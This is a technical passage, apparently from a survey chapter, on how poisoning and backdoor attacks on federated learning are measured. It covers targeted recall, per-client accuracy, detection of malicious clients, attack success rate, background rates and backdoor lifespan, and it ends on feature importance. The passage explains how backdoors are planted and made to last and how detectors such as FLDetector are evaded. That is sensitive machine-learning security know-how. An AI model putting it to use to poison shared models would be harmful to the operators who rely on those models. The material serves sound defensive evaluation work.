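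The gap between the two measures means the test set must also have been imbalanced. If class 0 made up ten of every nineteen test images, as in training, the figures without an attack are consistent, because the other nine classes average 48%, which gives an overall accuracy of 68%. Under attack, the same calculation gives about 45%, a little below the reported 48%. Both values are above the balanced result, so the comparison still holds.

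Khan and colleagues conclude that attacks affect dominant classes less, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about the measures. In the imbalanced run, class 0 lost 22 percentage points of accuracy and the other classes lost about 25 on average. The relative difference is clearer, since class 0 lost a quarter of its accuracy and the others lost more than half. The comparison with balanced data, where class 0 lost 58.5 points, probably exaggerates how much dominance protects a class. The attack hit class 0 unusually hard in that run, while the other nine classes still averaged about 45% accuracy afterwards.

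### Recall on the inputs under attack

A class can also be too broad a unit, because if an attacker wants a detector to miss three particular attacks, the results for the other attacks can hide the loss. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, studied this case with recordings from a small water-treatment plant built for research. Ten clients trained a detector to reproduce normal sensor readings and raise an alarm when it reproduced readings poorly. Three malicious clients mixed recordings of chosen attacks into their training data as if they were normal operation, so the detector also learned to reproduce those attacks.

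Attacks of all kinds make up less than 12% of the test record. The study therefore measures targeted recall, the share of readings from the malicious clients' chosen attacks that raise an alarm. The table gives averages over 20 runs with FedAvg. The baseline uses only the seven honest clients, so that losing three clients' data doesn't count as damage from poisoning.

| Measure | Seven honest clients | With three malicious clients |
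|---|---|---|
| F1 over the whole record | 0.771 | 0.773 |
| Recall on other attacks | 0.715 | 0.711 |
| Targeted recall | 0.198 | 0.133 |

The detector's recall on the attacks that the malicious clients targeted fell by a third, but its F1 score did not fall. Recall on those attacks was already low before the poisoning, so the clients were mostly hiding attacks that the detector tended to miss anyway.

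Nijsse and colleagues also report a larger average drop, 11.7 points, but it covers only the 11 runs in which poisoning caused a drop of at least one point. The average over all 20 runs is 6.5 points. The 11.7-point figure measures the damage when the attack works, while 6.5 points is the better estimate of what to expect from an attack.

Targeted recall can be measured only if the tester knows what the attacker chose to target. The tester knows this in an experiment, but on a live system the nearest substitute is to measure recall separately for every known type of attack and check whether it has dropped for any of them.

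### Accuracy for each client

The same model can serve some clients much worse than others. Let client $k$ have $m_k$ of the $m$ test examples, and let $A_k$ be the global model's accuracy on them. The overall accuracy on the pooled test data is then

$$A = \sum_k \frac{m_k}{m} A_k$$

A high value can therefore hide poor results at small clients. Accuracy can also differ widely between clients because they have different mixes of classes. Suppose that at one company in the invented example, 60% of flows are normal, 20% are scans and 20% are break-ins. With the per-class accuracies above, label flipping lowers the model's accuracy there from 94.1% to about 79.9%. At a second company with 90% normal traffic, 10% scans and no break-ins, accuracy rises slightly, from 96.8% to 97.0%, so that company has no reason to suspect an attack.

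Khan and colleagues measured this spread on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits in which each client is a different writer. They trained with 300 clients for 200 rounds, again using the trimmed mean. Without an attack, the global model reached 82% accuracy, and the accuracies of individual clients varied widely around this. The attack lowered global accuracy to 66%, and most clients scored below that. This can happen when clients with more test data do better, or when a few clients do very well and raise the average. Only two of the 50 defence papers they surveyed reported results for individual clients.

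In practice, the server has to get these figures from the clients because it has no access to their test data. Malicious clients can report any values, and an honest client with a small test set will report noisy ones.

### Off-diagonal errors without an attack

Heterogeneous data can produce patterns in a confusion matrix that look like poisoning. A model trained by a client that holds mostly sixes can reduce its training error by predicting "six" whenever an image is unclear. Its confusion matrix then has too many entries in the column for six. Classes that look alike, such as fours and nines, add errors in the cells where one is mistaken for the other.

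An early example is *Resilience of Wireless Ad Hoc Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks* by Tezuka, Ochiai and colleagues (2022). Their system has no server or global model. Devices exchange models directly with their neighbours, so each device has its own model and confusion matrix. They connected ten devices, numbered 0 to 9, in a line and gave each a training set in which 90% of the images showed the digit matching its number. An attacker next to device 9 kept sending it a poisoned model.

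When the attacker sent a model with random parameters, device 9 made many errors. Device 6 mislabelled some images as sixes, and device 4 read some nines as fours. Tezuka and colleagues attribute the errors at devices 4 and 6 to the uneven data and to the resemblance between fours and nines. This is plausible because each of the two devices tends to mislabel images as the digit it holds most of. Comparing these matrices with ones from the same devices without the attacker would test the explanation.

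In another test, the attacker sent a model trained with the labels of fours and nines swapped. Device 9 then read fours as nines but still recognised most nines, perhaps because its own data consisted mainly of correctly labelled nines. Device 4 misread slightly more nines than before. The poison may have spread along the line to device 4, but device 4 was already making this mistake because of its data.

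The traffic classifier has the same ambiguity. A row of 40, 2 and 8 for break-ins could come from label flipping or from honest clients that had hardly any break-ins to learn from. Subtracting the clean version's matrix removes the errors that the data cause by themselves:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 782 & 14 & 4 \\ 12 & 135 & 3 \\ 40 & 2 & 8 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 780 & 15 & 5 \\ 12 & 135 & 3 \\ 4 & 2 & 44 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 36 & 0 & -36 \end{pmatrix}$$

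Each row of the difference matrix adds up to zero because both versions classified the same flows. The 36 break-ins that moved to the normal column stand out, and the other changes are small enough to be chance. The comparison only works if both runs use the same clients and the same division of data. A live system has no attack-free copy to compare with. Its operator can use a matrix from an earlier round, but poisoning may already have affected it.

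### Judging clients instead of inputs

Some defences try to identify and exclude malicious clients. Papers on these defences report a different confusion matrix, in which the examples are clients and the classes are "honest" and "malicious". Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious clients that the defence flags. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) calculates both this way for the clients selected in a round. Other papers give the false positive rate, which is the share of honest clients flagged, and the false negative rate, which is the share of malicious clients missed.

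False positive and false negative rates are easy to mix up. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) defines them in the usual way, but its results fit the opposite definition. With 30% of clients malicious, it lists a false positive rate of 0, a false negative rate of 0.17 and a detection accuracy of 0.88 for one defence. Under the usual definition, the defence missed 17% of the malicious clients and made no other mistakes, so its detection accuracy should be 1 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 0.95. If it instead wrongly flagged 17% of the honest clients and made no other mistakes, its detection accuracy would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.17, which gives the reported 0.88.

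Such results can vary widely, as they do for the detection method FLDetector. It predicts each client's next update from the client's earlier updates and the change in the global model, then flags the group of clients whose updates differ most from the predictions. Khan and colleagues attacked it with updates designed to stay close to those predictions. In the table, 20% of the clients are malicious. FedSGD is a simpler variant of FedAvg in which each client computes one training step per round.

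| Data | Training method | Honest clients flagged | Malicious clients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | FedSGD | 45% | 100% |
| MNIST digits | FedAvg | 1% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | FedSGD | 62% | 30% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | FedAvg | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | FedSGD | 35% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | FedAvg | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST handwriting | Both | 0% | 100% |

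On MNIST with FedSGD, using FLDetector was worse than using nothing. Of the 100 clients, it flagged 36 honest ones and none of the 20 malicious ones. Excluding the flagged clients would raise the malicious share from 20% to 31%. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, it caught about 13 of the 20 malicious clients but also flagged 28 honest ones, a precision of roughly 32%.

FLDetector flagged no clients on FEMNIST, which still gives a detection accuracy of 80% because 80% of the clients were honest. The stalled traffic classifier scored 80% in the same way, by calling everything normal. FLDetector also missed every malicious client on FEMNIST in a test without the specially designed updates. Khan and colleagues attribute this to heterogeneous data, since each client has its own handwriting. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector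 often fails, and gives the same reason.

### Good detection and low damage

How well a defence identifies malicious clients does not always match how well it protects the model. The water-plant study measured both identification and damage for seven aggregation rules. The table covers 20 runs per rule and shows damage as the drop in targeted recall from the run without malicious clients.

| Rule | Malicious updates let in | Runs that lost at least 1 point | Average loss in those runs |
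|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 100% | 11 | 11.7 points |
| Norm bounding | 100% | 11 | 8.2 points |
| Median | 100% | 13 | 6.2 points |
| FoolsGold | 66% | 8 | 10.6 points |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 13 | 7.0 points |
| FLTrust | 22% | 5 | 2.2 points |
| Krum | 0% | 3 | 8.4 points |

FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates stay unusually similar to one another over many rounds. It let in a third fewer malicious updates than FedAvg, but in the runs with measurable damage it lost nearly as much accuracy. The median let in every malicious update but lost slightly less accuracy than the trimmed mean, which let in about a third. Krum let in none, yet three of its runs lost 8.4 points on average. Nijsse and colleagues attribute this to which honest client's update Krum happened to keep.

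The study's own defence excludes clients whose sensor data break physical relations, such as the one between a tank's water level and the flow into it. When attackers adjusted their data to pass this check, the defence excluded only 1.1 of the 3 malicious clients on average, but the damage still fell by 78%, averaged over five aggregation rules. Most of this reduction came from the adjustment, which made the poisoned data less harmful and cut the damage by 55% before any client was excluded.

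Two defences can even have nearly identical detection results but very different outcomes. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, FLDetector and a defence called DeepSight each judged 87% of clients correctly during a backdoor attack on a large image-classification task, and their error rates were within one percentage point of each other. But the backdoor worked on 45% of the targeted test images under FLDetector and on 9% under DeepSight. The detection figures are averages over all rounds, so they don't show when each defence missed the attackers or how much harm the missed updates could do, either of which could explain the difference.

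False alarms also reduce accuracy more on some datasets than on others. When every client was honest, FLDetector still flagged between 32% and 48% of them, depending on the data. Its final model was less accurate than that of the best defence in the same study, which kept nearly all honest clients. The gap was 2 points on MNIST digits and 13 points on the large image task. When the data are simple, the model can still learn enough from the remaining clients after the defence rejects half of them.

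Muallem and colleagues suggest identifying the malicious client in their voting intrusion detector by the sharp fall in its own model's accuracy. But the vote had already protected the combined model, so even perfect detection would have prevented almost no damage.

Detection matters more when a later step relies on it. FedRecover is meant to repair a poisoned model by excluding the clients flagged by a detector and estimating how training would have gone without them. Khan and colleagues applied it to the FEMNIST model whose accuracy had fallen from 82% to 66%. When the detector missed 30% of the malicious clients and flagged 30% of the honest ones, the repaired model's accuracy was only 67%. Asking clients for real updates in the first 20 rounds instead of the first 10 raised this to 70%. With both error rates at 50%, every client's accuracy was lower than the global model's before the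 repair.

A method can also detect malicious clients accurately but too late to prevent damage. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* proposes a method that looks for them after an attack, starting from an input that the poisoned model got wrong. It identified the malicious clients perfectly or almost perfectly in every experiment. By then the model has already learned the attack, so the operator still has to retrain or repair it.

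## Attack success rate and the measurement of backdoors

The clean test set contains no trigger, so testers measure a backdoor on a second set, made by adding the trigger to copies of clean examples. The attack success rate is the share of these copies that the model assigns to the attacker's target class.

Let $t$ be the target class and $\tau(x)$ the input $x$ with the trigger added. If $n_a$ test examples belong to classes other than $t$, the rate for a model $f$ is

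$$\text{ASR}(f) = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\, y_i \neq t} \mathbf{1}[f(\tau(x_i)) = t]$$

In the invented traffic example, the target class is normal traffic, so $n_a$ is 200 (150 scans and 50 break-ins). Writing the flag value into copies of these flows gives a second confusion matrix for each version.

| Version | True class of marked flows | Labelled normal | Labelled scan | Labelled break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
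| Clean | Scan | 12 | 135 | 3 |
| | Break-in | 4 | 2 | 44 |
| Backdoored | Scan | 142 | 8 | 0 |
| | Break-in | 46 | 0 | 4 |

The backdoored version labels 188 of the 200 marked flows as normal, an attack success rate of 94%. The clean version labels 16 as normal, or 8%. It makes the same 16 mistakes on the unmarked flows, so the flag value has no effect on it.

Label flipping doesn't need a second matrix, because the attacker doesn't change the inputs. If the malicious clients relabelled class $s$ as class $t$, the attack success rate is $C_{st}/n_s$, the cell for that error in the clean confusion matrix divided by its row total. The label-flipped version classifies 40 of 50 break-ins as normal (80%), compared with 4 of 50 (8%) for the clean version.

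Testers must add the trigger to the test copies in a way that an attacker could add it to real inputs. In *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that most attack code adds the trigger only after rescaling the input. One program also allowed images with the trigger to have impossible pixel values, and the attack became much weaker once they fixed this. Another used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it.

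### Which inputs to count

The formula leaves out examples of the target class because the model should give that answer anyway. If the tester marked all 1,000 flows, the clean version would correctly label 780 of the 800 normal flows as normal and wrongly label 16 others as normal. Its "success rate" would be 79.6%, although nobody attacked it. In general, if the target class makes up a share $\pi$ of the test set and the model recognises a share $R_t$ of its marked examples, counting everything gives

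$$\pi R_t + (1-\pi)\,\text{ASR}$$

Including target-class examples in the attack success rate adds almost ten percentage points to the score of a harmless model when there are ten equally common classes. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) exclude these examples for this reason when they test their defence, FedMAST, in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*.

The test set should also match the inputs the attacker targets. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) study a trigger that makes a model label planes as horses but is not meant to affect other classes. If the trigger worked on 90% of planes, testing it on all nine non-horse classes would give an attack success rate of about 10%.

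### The background rate

A model may assign some inputs to the target class even without an attack. The background rate is the attack success rate of a model trained only by honest clients. Subtracting it from the poisoned model's rate leaves the part that poisoning caused. For the traffic classifier, this is 94 − 8 = 86 points for the backdoor and 80 − 8 = 72 points for label flipping.

With a background rate of $b$, an attack can raise the ASR by at most $1-b$. Dividing the actual increase by this maximum gives $(\text{ASR}-b)/(1-b)$, which is 86/92, or 93%, for the backdoor. This version is useful for comparing two systems with very different background rates.

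The background rate is often below 1%, but it can be much higher when the attacker optimises the trigger against the model. Dao and colleagues measured background rates of up to 60% with such a trigger on CIFAR-10 photographs, before any client had begun poisoning. They explain that the optimised pattern contains features the model already associates with the target class.

Another of their results supports this explanation. A detection method caught 99.3% of the malicious updates, but one optimised trigger still succeeded every time. The method's precision was only 13.5%, about the same as flagging every client, so the global model can have learned very little from anyone during the attack. In such a case, the attack success rate mostly measures a weakness the model had from the start, which filtering out malicious clients can't remove. Because the attacker keeps adjusting the pattern, the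 background rate has to come from testing the final pattern on an unpoisoned model.

Attack success rate is also misleading for a model that gives every input the same label. The stalled traffic classifier labels every flow as normal, so its attack success rate is 100% even though it has no backdoor. If the target class were break-ins, its rate would be 0%. When the same flows are tested without the trigger, the stalled version stays at 100%, while the backdoored version drops from 94% to 8%.

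Syros and colleagues tested FLAME, a defence that groups updates, limits their size and adds noise, on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data. In one setting, the attack success rate of 0.0% was misleading because accuracy was 10.00%, which is what random guessing among ten classes would achieve. They point out that the model had learned nothing useful.

Their definition of a successful attack avoids this trap by considering only rounds in which the model works. If $A_r$ is the accuracy in round $r$ and $\lambda$ is the lowest acceptable accuracy, the attack succeeds when

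$$\min_{r:\, A_r \ge \lambda} \text{ASR}_r \ge c$$

for a chosen threshold $c$. This is a demanding standard for the attacker. A defender should look at the highest rate over the same rounds instead, since the server might deploy the model from any of them.

### Accuracy and attack success in the same experiment

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested both their attacks, the circles labelled as donuts and the backdoor with the white corner pattern, on the same model with the same clients, so the measures can be compared directly. The model had learned to recognise the ten kinds of sketch before federated training began. The ten clients then trained only its last layer, which has 12,810 of the model's 970,762 parameters. All ten took part in each of the 50 rounds, and each setting had a single run.

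For the backdoor, the malicious clients added a pattern to a fifth of their training sketches. The test set had 5,000 sketches, 500 of each kind. The attack success rate for label flipping covers the 500 circles. The rate for the backdoor covers the 4,500 sketches that are not donuts, with the pattern added to them. These are the final results with plain averaging.

| Malicious clients | Share of training circles relabelled | Accuracy | Circles read as donuts |
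|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 97.62% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 97.64% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 96.48% | 12.60% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 97.68% | 0.60% |
| 10 | 100% | 87.92% | 97.80% |

| Malicious clients | Share of all training sketches marked | Accuracy | Marked sketches read as donuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 97.64% | 0.42% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 97.64% | 0.73% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 97.34% | 21.87% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 97.10% | 31.27% |
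| 10 | 20.0% | 96.84% | 54.71% |

The top rows give the background rates, which amount to 3 of 500 circles and 19 of 4,500 marked sketches.

Accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor, and neither would a confusion matrix on clean sketches. With three malicious clients, accuracy fell by 0.30 points, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between runs, while the attack success rate rose by more than 21 points. Even when the model classified over half of the marked sketches as donuts, accuracy was only 0.80 points below the run without an attack.

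For label flipping, accuracy and the attack success rate measure the same damage on different scales. Circles are a tenth of the test set, so a 12.00-point rise in the attack success rate should lower accuracy by 1.20 points, and the actual drop was 1.14 points. With all clients malicious, the predicted drop was 9.72 points and the actual drop was 9.70. The clean confusion matrix would have shown these errors in the cell for circles classified as donuts.

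The attack success rate of 97.80% does not by itself show whether the model still worked. A model that labels everything as a donut could also have a high rate, but its accuracy would be 10%, while this model's accuracy was 87.92%.

The rates may be somewhat low for this kind of attack. The model had already trained on 403 of the 500 test circles before the federated rounds, which may have made those circles harder to flip. Freezing most of the model also made the backdoor harder to learn. Longer training would probably have strengthened it, because with five malicious clients the rate was still climbing, from 27.31% in round 40 to 31.27% in round 50. FLTrust slowed the backdoor but did not stop it, as the rate still rose from 3.00% to 4.02% over the same ten rounds.

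### Final, average and highest rates

As with accuracy, the attack success rate in the final round may be a peak or a dip. An average over the last rounds is steadier but lags behind a rising rate. Subramanian and colleagues average over the last 100 of 200 rounds. When half of the clients in each round were malicious, this average was 8.15%, but the rate in the final round was 14.32%.

Dao and colleagues start from a model that has finished ordinary training, attack it for 300 rounds, and then continue training with honest clients for another 300. They report the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack and the highest rate in any round. They also report the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack stops in which the rate remains above 50%. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a trigger with a fixed pattern. The robust learning rate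 is a rule that reverses the server's step for a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction.

| Aggregation rule | Average rate | Highest rate | Lifespan in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 99.6% | 30 |
| Norm bounding | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 |
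| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 |

Krum does best on all three measures, but the ranking of the other rules depends on the measure. FoolsGold has the highest average attack success rate, but its backdoor lasted only about 30 rounds. FedAvg has a lower average, but its backdoor lasted 263 rounds. The robust learning rate does well on average attack success rate but has the highest maximum of all the rules.

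When Dao and colleagues made the server take larger steps towards the clients' updates, the backdoor grew faster during the attack and faded faster afterwards, so the same change can speed up both learning and forgetting a backdoor.

### How long a backdoor lasts

Lifespan depends heavily on the threshold. With norm bounding, the fixed-pattern trigger averaged 48.9% and had a lifespan of 127 rounds. Another attack averaged 46.8% under the same rule but had a lifespan of zero, and it never rose far above the 50% threshold. A lifespan of zero can therefore mean either that the model lost the backdoor at once or that the attack never exceeded the threshold.

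The length of the experiment also limits the measured lifespan. Several attacks in BackFed have a lifespan of 299 rounds, which means the backdoor was still above the threshold when the experiment ended.

Definitions differ as well. Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025), in *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, define it as the last round in which the rate exceeds a threshold $x$:

$$\ell_x = \max\{r : \text{ASR}_r > x\}$$

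Suppose that after an attack stops, the attack success rates in successive rounds are 70%, 60%, 40%, 55% and 30%. With a threshold of 50%, the backdoor lasts two rounds if only the first unbroken run above the threshold counts, three if every round above it counts, and until the fourth of these rounds by the formula. The formula counts rounds from the start of training, so its result includes the rounds of the attack.

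This difference matters for unstable rules. Under the robust learning rate, one attack's success rate averaged only 2.8% over the last 30 rounds, so it can have exceeded 50% in at most one of them. But the attack's lifespan was 133 rounds, so its success rate must have jumped again around or after the end of the attack. An average taken during the attack would miss this.

Vuillod and colleagues showed that the length of the attack can reverse a ranking. They adapted a large image model with 85.9 million parameters to classify satellite photographs. The clients trained the whole model in some runs and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) in others, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. The rank sets the size of these matrices, and at rank 2 the clients trained only about 81,000 parameters.

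With a 30-round attack, models with a lower rank lost the backdoor sooner. For one attack, the 60% lifespan was 400 rounds at rank 32 and 90 at rank 8. Lower-rank models kept the backdoor longer when the attack lasted 200 rounds. The table shows the results for a simple fixed trigger.

| What the clients trained | 60% lifespan after a 200-round attack |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 330 rounds |
| Rank 32 | 760 rounds |
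| Rank 8 | 970 rounds |
| Rank 2 | More than 1,500 rounds |

A low-rank model learns more slowly, so a short attack ends before the model has fully learned the backdoor. But later honest training also changes the model more slowly, so a backdoor lasts longer once fully learned. Resetting 1% of the added parameters every five rounds removed the backdoor from the rank-2 model within a few hundred rounds and lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

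When Vuillod and colleagues attacked the whole model for 40, 70 and 100 rounds, the attack success rates at the end were 93.5%, 99.1% and 99.8%. These rates would not have predicted that the backdoor from the longest attack would last more than three times as long as the one from the shortest. Once the rate is close to 100%, it can barely rise, but continuing the attack can still make the backdoor last longer.

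### Split, natural and rare triggers

An attacker can split a trigger among several malicious clients, each of which trains on only one piece. The test then has to use the assembled trigger, as Subramanian and colleagues do, because the attacker will later put the assembled trigger into inputs. A test with a single piece could miss the backdoor.

Results for split triggers vary widely. With FedAvg on CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 37.8% for a split trigger and 58.2% for a whole one with the same number of pixels. On handwriting from FEMNIST, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%. They attribute the split trigger's lower rates to random client selection, which seldom brings the pieces together in the same round. Vuillod and colleagues point out that the original study of split triggers used four times as many malicious clients for the split attack as for the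 attack it was compared with.

A tester has to find real examples of a natural trigger, such as the green cars that a model classifies as birds, because it can't be added to other images like a pattern. There may not be many such examples. Suppose a tester finds 20 pictures of green cars, and the poisoned model labels 15 of them as birds. The attack success rate is 75%, with a standard error of about 10 points. If those pictures belong to a clean test set of 10,000, the backdoor can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

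Natural triggers also make the background harder to measure, because there is no otherwise identical picture without the property. The tester can run an unpoisoned model on the same green cars, or compare them with cars of other colours. The second comparison is weaker, since green cars may differ from other cars in more than their colour.

A high attack success rate on rare inputs, called edge cases, means little without the rate at which a model trained without the attack makes the same errors, since that model may also misclassify unusual inputs. Dao and colleagues conclude that backdoors on rare inputs usually last longer than those on fixed patterns, though this depends on the data. They reason that ordinary training examples disrupt backdoors on rare inputs less. With FedAvg on FEMNIST, the backdoor lasted 198 rounds for rare inputs and 48 for a fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10, the lifespans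 were 0 and 263 rounds respectively, but the success rate for rare inputs peaked at only 50.5%, so the lifespan could hardly exceed zero however slowly the backdoor faded.

### Models split by feature

In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different features of the same people or objects. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that predicts risk with help from a wearable device maker and a healthcare centre. Each partner converts its features into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the insurer's model combines the embeddings into a prediction.

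The partners take part in every prediction, so a malicious one can add a trigger directly to its embedding, and the trigger may never appear in any raw record. To measure the attack success rate, a tester has to insert the trigger into that partner's embedding and combine that embedding with unmodified embeddings from the other partners.

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, BVBench, to compare nine such attacks under the same conditions. Earlier papers mostly used CIFAR-10 images cut into parts, whereas BVBench adds five data sets whose features naturally come from different sources. Success rates varied widely between data sets, and one attack's rate was 6.76% on one and 99.15% on another.

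The published rates are averages over all possible target classes, which can hide what the trigger does. If a trigger makes the model give the same answer whichever class the attacker wanted, the rate is 100% for one target class and 0% for all others, so the average over $k$ classes is $1/k$. An attack called BAEVFL scored 33.33% on data with three classes and 5.56% on data with eighteen, which match 1/3 and 1/18 to two decimal places.

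On the three-class data, accuracy without the trigger was normal. The attack probably overrode the model's answer but didn't let the attacker choose the new one. This could also explain why the attack success rate on that data fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive passes through the training data and returned to 100% two passes later. If the fixed answer changed during training, the rate for any one target class would switch between these extremes.

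Results for separate target classes are more informative. On the satellite data in BVBench, almost every attack worked best when the target was the most common class. When one attack tried to plant triggers for all classes at once, its success rate was 100% for the most common class, but it failed completely for the rest.

BVBench also measures utility recovery, the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. A defence can lower the attack success rate by replacing the attacker's answer with a different wrong one. On the three-class data, the VFLMonitor defence cut the average attack success rate from 73.68% to 29.03%, but utility recovery also fell, from 35.66% to 31.79%.

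The two figures without the defence add up to more than 100%. An input from outside the target class can't be both classified correctly and assigned to the target class, so at least one of the figures must include inputs that already belonged to that class. The traffic example leaves out target-class flows, and there the backdoored version classifies 12 of the 200 marked flows correctly, a utility recovery of 6%.

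### Triggers that the tester does not know

The tester must know the trigger to measure any of these rates. In an experiment, the researchers know it because they plant it themselves. The operator of a live system can measure the rate for any pattern they think of, but a low rate rules out only that pattern.

Trying every possible value works for very simple triggers. If the flag field in the traffic records has 256 possible values, testing each one on 200 flows takes 51,200 predictions, and a value with an attack success rate of 94% would stand out. A trigger that combines four such fields has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the same test would need about 860 billion predictions.

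A faster approach is to let an optimiser search for the trigger. For each possible target class $t$, it looks for a small change $\delta$ that moves many different inputs into that class:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i+\delta),\, t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The loss $L$ is small when the model predicts class $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes. If a much smaller change is enough to make the model predict one class than the others, the model may have a backdoor for that class.

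FLIP, a defence that Syros and colleagues tested, builds on this idea. Its clients reconstruct possible triggers during local training and train the model to resist them, and the system gives no prediction when the model's confidence is low. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients and 5% poisoned data. Neurotoxin and Chameleon are attacks designed to make backdoors last longer.

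| Attack | No defence | FLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fixed trigger | 98.4% | 48.8% |
| Neurotoxin | 98.2% | 73.4% |
| Chameleon | 100.0% | 98.0% |

FLIP halved the attack success rate for the plain trigger but barely affected Chameleon. When there was no attack, it reduced accuracy from 87.56% to 81.25%. It also took up to 57 hours in a setting where a lighter defence took about 30 minutes. These results don't show how often FLIP's search found the actual trigger, because the attack success rate can also fall when the system rejects uncertain inputs or when training makes the model more resistant in general.

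A search for small changes will also probably miss a trigger that is a natural property, such as the colour of a car, because it is not one small pattern that can be added to every image. The search can also find effective patterns that nobody planted, as the 60% background rate for an optimised trigger shows. A tester should therefore run the same search on a model from a trusted source, if one exists, to see how small a change can alter a clean model's output.

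In vertical federated learning, the party that makes the predictions can look for unusual embeddings without knowing the trigger. Zhao and colleagues scored how far each embedding differs from the normal range. They measured detection by the probability that a triggered embedding scores higher than a clean one, which would be 50% by guessing. This probability was close to 100% for effective attacks and about 60% to 70% for attacks with a success rate below 20%. The check works best on the most harmful attacks, but future attackers could design triggers that keep embeddings within the normal range.

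## What relative feature importance measures

Feature importance measures how much the quality of a model's predictions depends on each input feature, such as the number of packets in a network flow. Accuracy, confusion matrices and attack success rate are instead calculated by counting predictions.

The phrase "relative feature importance" has two meanings. In many applied papers, it means a feature's share of the total importance of all features, so the values must add up to 100%. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a different measure of the same name, which gives a feature's importance relative to a chosen set of other features.

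### Shuffling one feature

Both meanings build on permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (models that combine many decision trees). It works with any model:

1. Measure the model's error on a test set.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the examples and leave everything else in place.
3. Measure the error of the same model again, without retraining it.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one.
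5. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the results.

The test examples must be new to the model. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that even random noise can look important on the training data.

The clean version of the invented traffic classifier gets 41 of 1,000 flows wrong. Suppose it uses five features and shuffling them gives these results.

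| Shuffled feature | Wrong flows | Permutation importance | Importance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 131 | 9.0 points | 45% |
| Packets | 101 | 6.0 points | 30% |
| Bytes | 81 | 4.0 points | 20% |
| Duration | 51 | 1.0 point | 5% |
| Flag field | 41 | 0.0 points | 0% |

Shares let us compare results on different scales. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) give an example in *xplainfi*, which presents an R package of that name. They simulated an outcome equal to $2x_1 + x_3$ plus a little noise. Two other features, $x_2$ and $x_4$, have no effect, but $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The importance of $x_1$ was 6.67 for a random forest, measured by squared error, and 1.62 for another tree-based model, measured by the proportion of variance explained. These numbers aren't comparable, but the corresponding shares, 77% and 81%, are.

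Shares don't show the overall size of the effect. If every feature's importance halves, the shares stay the same. Some papers instead divide each feature's importance by that of the top feature, as Ewald and colleagues do in one figure. On that scale, packets would score 67% in the table above.

### Resampling a feature given others

Shuffling breaks a feature's link with the correct answer, but also its links with all other features. König and colleagues let the tester choose which of those links to keep. Let $X_j$ be the feature of interest, $X_R$ the model's other features, $Y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction. For a chosen set of variables $G$, relative feature importance is

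$$\text{RFI}_j^G = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j^G, X_R))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X_j, X_R))\big]$$

The replacement $\tilde{X}_j^G$ is a random draw from the distribution of $X_j$ given the example's values for the variables in $G$. The draw uses no other information about the example.

If $G$ is empty, the draw comes from all values of the feature, as in shuffling, so the result is permutation importance. If $G$ contains all the other features, the result is conditional importance, which measures what the feature adds when the rest are known. Other choices of $G$ lie between these two.

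A simpler invented model allows exact arithmetic. It predicts a risk score for a flow by adding up packets, bytes and duration, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Packets and bytes have a correlation of 0.9, packets and duration 0.6, and bytes and duration 0.5. The model is correct except for random noise. With squared error, a feature with weight $\beta_j$ then has the importance

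$$\text{RFI}_j^G = 2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j \mid X_G)$$

where the variance is what remains uncertain about the feature once $G$ is known. Hooker and Mentch (2019) derive the two extreme cases for linear models in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, and the same calculation covers the cases between. For packets, which have a weight of 1, it goes as follows:

- With $G$ empty, the whole variance of 1 remains, so the importance is 2.00.
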